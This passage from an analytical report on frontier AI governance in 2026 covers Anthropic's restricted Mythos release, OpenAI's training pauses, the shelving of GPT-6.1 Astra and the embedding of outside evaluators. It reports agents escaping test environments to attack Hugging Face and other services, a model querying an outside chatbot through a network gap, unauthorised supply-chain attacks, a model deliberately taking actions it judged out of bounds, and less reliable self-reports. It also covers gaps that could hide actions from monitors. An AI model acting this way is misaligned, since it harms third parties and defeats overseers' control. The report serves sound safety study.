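AISI's simulations were also easier than real attacks on well-protected organisations. No defenders tried to stop the model, and it was not penalised for setting off alarms. The testers also told it to attack and gave it network access. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against strong defences. These tests did not directly measure the model's ability to find unknown flaws in widely used software, which was Anthropic's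 main reason for withholding it. The best evidence for that ability came from companies that confirmed and fixed the flaws.

### How soon others had a similar model

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 58 days after Anthropic's staff started using it. AISI found the two models similarly capable, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Willison pointed out on 30 April that, unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone. Schneier (2026) added in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that a smaller, cheaper model could do equally well with more help from its user.

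The public did not necessarily get every capability that AISI had measured when GPT-5.5 became generally available, because a developer's filters and refusals can stop an ordinary user from getting help with an attack that the underlying model could carry out. It is less certain how well OpenAI's safeguards did this. An anonymous comment below Schneier's post mentions a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, but this is weak evidence. In late May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. However, Anthropic had an interest in making GPT-5.5's release look premature.

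Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported in April that OpenAI planned to offer a separate security product only to a small group of partners. OpenAI therefore chose a staged release for this specialised tool while selling a general model of similar ability to everyone.

GPT-5.5 made Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos much less useful, because an attacker who could get past OpenAI's safeguards no longer needed Mythos. Some of the benefit remained, since the newer version of Mythos did better in AISI's simulations. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, though by AISI's measure OpenAI already had one before the end of April.

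AISI considers hacking abilities increasingly a by-product of better programming and longer independent work, which every frontier developer is trying to improve. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend. A single developer can delay public access to its own model, but it probably can't keep this kind of ability scarce for long.

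Open-weight models took longer. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The gap was therefore at most about six months from the April announcement, or seven and a half months from when Anthropic's staff got the model. GLM-5.3 may have had the ability for some time before Anthropic said so. The estimate is close to the seven months by which Chinese models trail American ones on average on Epoch AI's index, and longer than the recent four-month gap between open-weight and closed models. It relies only on Anthropic's comparison, and the company has long argued for keeping advanced chips from China.

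Anthropic's delay did not obviously postpone open-weight models with this ability. It gave defenders time with the tool while most attackers lacked it. That period was shorter than the gap between Mythos Preview and comparable open-weight models because GPT-5.5 arrived first.

Anthropic's restraint did not visibly slow its rivals either. Meta released Muse Spark the day after the Mythos announcement, and OpenAI followed about two weeks later. This is only weak evidence against the prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals slow down when one company credibly does so, because both companies must have been preparing their releases before April and Anthropic had not slowed its research. Its employees kept using Mythos, and Anthropic claimed in the system card that the model had made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees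 4x more productive* questioned what this figure meant and whether it was plausible. If the true gain was even a small part of that, Anthropic was using the withheld model to speed up work on its next ones.

### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The June expansion brought the total to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, but the new ones had to meet security requirements before getting access. Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, came out a week after the expansion, so most of the new organisations probably had little time with Mythos before then. Anthropic thought hundreds of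 thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to such tools.

Anthropic reported on 22 May that the early partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, most of them in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of fixes into one release.

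Repairs to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and published these figures for serious flaws:

| Stage by 22 May | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as high or critical severity | 6,202 |
| Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, had examined | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed as real | 1,587 |
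| Reviewers confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed | 75 |

The stages are not an exact sequence, because Anthropic reported some flaws without a review when maintainers asked it to. Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and put the figure at 97 of 1,596, or 6%. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said that it was early to judge, since software companies usually allow 90 days for a fix, and that it had probably missed some fixes.

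Under the 90-day custom, a maintainer who learned of a flaw on the day of the April announcement would have had until 6 July to fix it, but GPT-5.5 came out on day 16 and Fable 5 on day 63. Large companies with their own security teams could do a lot in that time, but many volunteers could not. A longer delay would have helped the volunteers only if OpenAI had waited too, or if they had also received more people and money for repairs.

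Not all of the repairs can be credited to withholding the model. Anthropic could have given defenders the same free access while selling Mythos to everyone, and they would have found the same flaws. The delay prevented attackers from using Mythos to find those flaws at the same time. Businesses also used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, through a new Anthropic security product to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were this fast mostly because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

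According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The restriction was still useful, since a few intruders can do less than millions of users, but each additional partner gave outsiders another possible way in.

### What the delay cost Anthropic

In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI accused Anthropic of caring mainly about winning the race. Amodei responded by listing nine decisions that he said had cost the company money but made AI safer. One was keeping Mythos-class models from the public between February and June, and he said that in doing so "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said that the delay had given many companies time to strengthen their systems, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). His estimate needs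 checking, because he was defending his company's reputation days before it published its prospectus.

Test results support the claim that Anthropic had a lead. In April, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a difficult programming test, while its best public competitor scored 57.7%, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. Programming tools are Anthropic's main business, so this lead was valuable. By the time Fable 5 came out, the lead had disappeared on at least one broad measure, Epoch AI's index, where Fable 5 was level with the version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier.

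The length of the lead is less clear. About two months passed between 24 February and GPT-5.5's release, which is less than "several". Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports the commentator Ramez Naam's estimate that Mythos put Anthropic only narrowly ahead of OpenAI, though the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that Naam's comparison was meaningful. Anthropic could not have released the model on the day its staff first used it, because the company still had to finish and test it. If the model could have been ready by the April announcement, the safety delay lasted nine weeks, in which Anthropic lost about 16 days as the clear public leader and then spent seven weeks without a generally available model that matched GPT-5.5.

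Anthropic's revenue grew faster during the delay than after it. Quarterly revenue more than doubled between the first two quarters of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and the company made its first operating profit in the second, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Nearly all of that growth must have come from models other than Fable 5, which was available for only three weeks of the second quarter and was under government export restrictions for most of that time. In the third quarter, with Fable 5 on sale, revenue rose by about 45%.

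This shows that Anthropic could afford the delay, but the delay may still have reduced its revenue. Customers who were already buying Claude Opus might have paid more for Mythos, and some who chose GPT-5.5 in April might have chosen Anthropic. The slower third quarter had other likely causes. Mowshowitz blamed problems with how Fable retained customers' data, disappointment with several Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI. Losing the early lead may have contributed, but nobody outside the company can separate its effect from the others. The $100 million in free use was a small direct expense, less than 1% of one quarter's revenue.

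### Whether scarcity was good marketing

Big Technology asked whether calling a model the most dangerous had become a way of calling it the most powerful. The announcement certainly brought attention that advertising could not have bought. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about the model, and many of the world's largest technology companies publicly joined the project. Once their free credits ran out, participants would also pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came around the time of a product launch or a step towards its share sale, but concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned this. There were so many launches and financial announcements that year that some of this overlap was likely to happen by chance.

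The danger was real enough that publicity cannot fully explain why Anthropic withheld the model. AISI confirmed that the model could carry out attacks no earlier model had completed, and Mozilla and others fixed the flaws it found. Mowshowitz argued that a bluff would have been exposed quickly with so many security companies involved. Willison, an independent developer who could not use the model, thought the risks were credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a narrower criticism, pointing out that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with traditional tools for finding flaws or reported how often the model raised false alarms on its tests. Anthropic partly answered the second point in May, when reviewers confirmed about 91% of the serious open-source findings they checked.

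In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also cited Mythos as proof that AI models had become strategically important, and he called for mandatory outside testing, with a government power to block unsafe releases. This proposal does not fit a pure marketing campaign, because such a law would restrict Anthropic's own products. But it could burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic, so the proposal is not conclusive evidence of his motives.

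A shortage of computing power is a more serious alternative explanation. R&D World argued that the shortage probably influenced the decision, because Anthropic was already struggling to serve its customers. Three days before the announcement, the company had stopped subscribers from using their plans with outside agent software, and its website had been available only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos to everyone in April, it gave up less by waiting than Amodei suggested.

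That would also make the delay less convincing as a costly signal, because a careless company with too few chips might also have limited its largest model to a few rich customers and described this as caution. Anthropic's work on safeguards and its free access for defenders are harder to explain this way, but outsiders would need to know how much computing power it had in April to tell how much revenue it gave up.

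## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: paused training and a shelved release

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in the spring of 2026 but continued to use and improve it. That summer, OpenAI slowed its development work by twice pausing some training and testing of its most capable models. In September, it dropped a model it had planned to release in October.

The first pause followed an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report.

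Astra is the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, and Sol and Luna are cheaper versions. The table lists OpenAI's decisions alongside what its rivals were doing. Rivals' November launch dates are from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and their September dates are from Reuters, 9to5Mac and 9to5Google.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Says Astra may have reached the Critical level for hacking and pauses some work on it | |
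| 12 August | | xAI releases Grok 4.6 |
| 14 August | | Anthropic says its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| 18 August | Discloses a two-week training pause | |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest training run | |
| 31 August | | Anthropic discloses pauses of its own |
| 1 September | Classes Astra as Critical | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | Begins a limited rollout of GPT-6 Astra | |
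| 20 September | Begins a second pause | |
| 22 September | Releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 29 September | Releases GPT-6.1 Sol | |
| 30 September | | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 1 October | Resumes training | |
| 9–12 November | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2; Google releases Gemini 4 Carbon and Hydrogen |
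| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | |

### What stopped in August

Most of the paused work involved reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes four separate restrictions:

- Straight after the July incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then reviewed the other work case by case.
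- For two weeks, it paused RL training of its latest models intended for release.
- It held back its largest planned RL run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.
- From 7 August, it paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. Much of this work was still on hold on 18 August.

Smaller-scale training and testing continued, and OpenAI did not list pre-training among the work it had stopped. It gave no start or end date for the two-week pause and described it in the past tense, so the public seems to have learned of it only after it ended. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a developer slowing a model's development specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had delayed only the release of Mythos.

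OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its expanded monitoring system, which examines what models do and how they reason, permanently adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI can therefore do about 83% (1/1.2) as much of that work as it could without monitoring. A rival that skips the monitoring avoids this loss, which puts OpenAI at the kind of disadvantage that Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model.

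### Astra's rating and release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats a model as Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

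Further tests settled the question when Astra used flaws it had found itself to break out of a well-protected browser and, in a separate test, to take full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The rollout began two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

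The safeguards had to address both misuse by attackers and harmful actions the model took without being asked. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made five would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915⁵). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's other filters would catch some of them, but refusals alone would not be enough to stop repeated attempts.

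The evidence conflicts on whether Astra takes fewer unrequested actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built a test based on the July incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in simulations by Britain's AISI, Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway.

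AISI tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have realised that it was in a simulation. The missing safeguards cannot explain why the results differed, because OpenAI also ran its test without production safeguards. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI had designed its test around the July incident and trained Astra with that kind of failure in mind, while AISI looked for a different one. AISI published its findings on 28 September, according to The Next Web, more than three weeks after the rollout began.

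OpenAI offered Astra to businesses first so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this to the restricted release of Mythos. But the head start was much shorter than Mythos's nine weeks, because OpenAI promised in its launch announcement that paying ChatGPT users would get access within days. OpenAI kept Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

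### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a research model that should have had no internet access found a gap in OpenAI's network settings and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this in under 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In August, OpenAI had said that if a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alarm counted as critical, staff missed that deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI had restarted its largest run only 23 days earlier, on the grounds that new security requirements were in place.

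OpenAI stopped the run and then paused any training, evaluation or internal use of its most capable models that involved tools. Eight days later, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It could continue without asking for permission, sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its own actions less reliably. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

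Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had been trying to reduce what it calls model laziness, in which a model gives up before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to make a model that works through obstacles but stops at the limits of its permission. Making the model less lazy may therefore have helped cause it to exceed those limits.

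These faults would also have made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product. A company that lets an agent handle its accounts needs the agent to ask before exceeding its instructions and to report truthfully what it did. The decision fits the trust hypothesis better than most of the earlier cases do, because customers could have noticed the problem and left.

OpenAI also gave up less by shelving the model than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and the next day, when OpenAI held its developer conference, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" for programming and office work at a fifth of Astra's price. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, customers would have had it for between 17 and 47 days before its successor appeared.

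### How training resumed

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. Before resuming, it had teams of its own agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through software flaws and faulty settings, which OpenAI then fixed. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Frontier models now practise browsing on a stored copy of web pages during RL training, and OpenAI has made continuous security testing one of the conditions for approving new runs.

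In practice, OpenAI relied on its own judgement when it restarted training, three weeks before it disclosed all this on 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

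OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. It is also the company's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out the same day and includes a test for deception, one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The launch came eight days after that of Claude Fable 5.2 and, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. But Anthropic and Google also launched models that month, so almost any date would have been close to a rival's launch.

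### Whether OpenAI followed its framework

| Decision | What the framework required | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause after the July incident | OpenAI cited no requirement | Went beyond it |
| Partial pause of Astra work from 7 August | A halt in development of a Critical model until OpenAI had worked out adequate safeguards | Followed it, if the new controls were adequate |
| Release of Astra from 3 September | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Followed it, in OpenAI's own judgement |
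| Second pause from 20 September | OpenAI resumed on security grounds, without reference to a capability threshold | Apparently went beyond it |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Jain referred to the company's bar for safety and alignment | Probably went beyond it |

The August decision on Astra is the most debatable. OpenAI never completely halted the model's development. Before it was sure that Astra was Critical, it set stricter controls and let work continue where they were in place, which is a reasonable reading of the rule. But OpenAI itself judged the controls to be adequate, and the September escape exposed gaps in its network restrictions. It is less certain that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond the framework, because a Critical model also needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions, and GPT-6.1 Astra was more prone to such actions.

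In its three announcements about Astra in August and early September, OpenAI did not cite the framework's clause about less careful rivals, which it could have used to argue for an exception.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising the framework and wanted it to cover training as well as deployment. OpenAI had already changed its practice in at least one respect by requiring Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Shortly before the Axios report, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each type of risk now reported to Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity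 Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection. On 14 August, the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI announced its pauses four days later, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public.

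The contrast was smaller than it looked. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. If those weeks fell before the announcement, Anthropic was probably already holding back some training when it said that no pause was necessary. The two statements are compatible if the first meant only that Anthropic did not need to stop work on a whole model, but readers in mid-August could not have known about the narrower pause.

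Anthropic's pause is weak evidence for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' prediction that rivals slow down when one company credibly does so, because Anthropic had incidents of its own to deal with and may have paused before it knew that OpenAI had. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after its disclosure, so the pause did not visibly delay its products.

### Why OpenAI slowed down

The framework best explains the events of 7 August. OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra had reached a threshold the company had defined years earlier, and within a day it announced the result and restricted work on the model. Astra had played no part in the July attack. Without a written threshold, OpenAI could more easily have treated the results as good news about a product.

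The July incident better explains the wider training pause, which covered models that OpenAI had not rated Critical. The incident probably also led OpenAI to read its own rules more strictly. In February, OpenAI argued that its requirement for safeguards against a model's own harmful aims did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex. By August, it required monitoring for unauthorised actions in all RL training and tool-using tests of models at least as capable as Sol. More capable models may account for some of this change, but OpenAI named the incident as one of its two main reasons for slowing down.

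Legal and public exposure is harder to separate from the incident that caused it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, any of which might have a claim against it, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also needed to keep its staff. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, though not necessarily because of safety concerns. Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without a pause. Exposure explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra less well because outsiders had not seen the test results, although OpenAI would have had to publish some of them if it had released the model.

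Competition did not prevent any of these decisions, even though Anthropic released two strong models in September. This counts against the simplest version of the racing hypothesis. It also weakens Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would do a company too much harm, at least for short pauses, though a six-month pause would be a much harder test. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks and later for 11 days, and its revenue for the quarter still rose by nearly half.

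Withholding a model from the public also does little to prevent accidents inside the company. The July attack involved a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release, and the September escape involved another research model. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees proposed keeping such models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the company said it had delayed pre-training of a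 recent model to improve security.

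## The attempt to agree on a slower pace, July to December 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided on their own to pause some of their work. A petition by AI company employees that summer called instead for an international framework that could slow the whole industry. Amodei made a similar case in September, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. Over the next three months, Anthropic and OpenAI did more to let outsiders inspect their work than to slow it down.

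### From the petition to the White House accord

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

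Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers now have something to study. He argued that spending an extra year or two on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger. He used "pacing" to mean companies taking enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirming that they had done so, rather than halting training.

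His plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, all expressed support, according to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with the call for a slowdown, The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

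On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump and Nvidia could sign it while opposing a slowdown because it deals with how companies check their safeguards and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

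OpenAI has since said that its agreements with outside assessors support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic had carried out Amodei's promise by admitting its first embedded evaluators a month before those agreements.

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors,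 but says it will try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing what was removed. The team works separately from other METR staff, so even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see its work.

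These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cited a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more flexible. The day before the announcement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access.

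Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic chooses its evaluators and compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is probably that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

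### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce studies how well evaluations of AI models work, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms of the agreements.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
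|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
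| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The assessors have broad access, including to unreleased models and records of misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about it. A careful assessment of any of these claims would be valuable.

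But the assessors have less access than employees do. They cannot read Slack, where much of a company's daily discussion takes place, and OpenAI restricts whom they can talk to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements confirm several of these restrictions.

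According to Apollo, OpenAI may ask it to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that none of the four collaborations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This was the first job Amodei had given embedded evaluators, and it is the one that matters most for an agreement between rivals. Nathan Calvin called the METR assessment extremely narrow but considered the four collaborations a reasonable first step.

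Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, saw outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three are not neutral, since OpenAI apparently dismissed them over how they shared information with outsiders, but the published terms support their complaint.

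OpenAI's earlier arrangement shows why continuing access would help. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A team already inside the company would have known the systems before the incident and could have taken longer to read the records.

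### Anthropic's development speeds up

METR ran a separate study at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to measure how fast the company was improving its models. Amodei published his call for a slowdown in the middle of the study. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

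METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its estimate from Anthropic's index of test results was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic system card had given 1.7 times, but METR's estimate also covered models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

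The index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

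Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Any agreement to slow down faces this difficulty, because the information that would best show how fast a company is moving may also help its rivals speed up.

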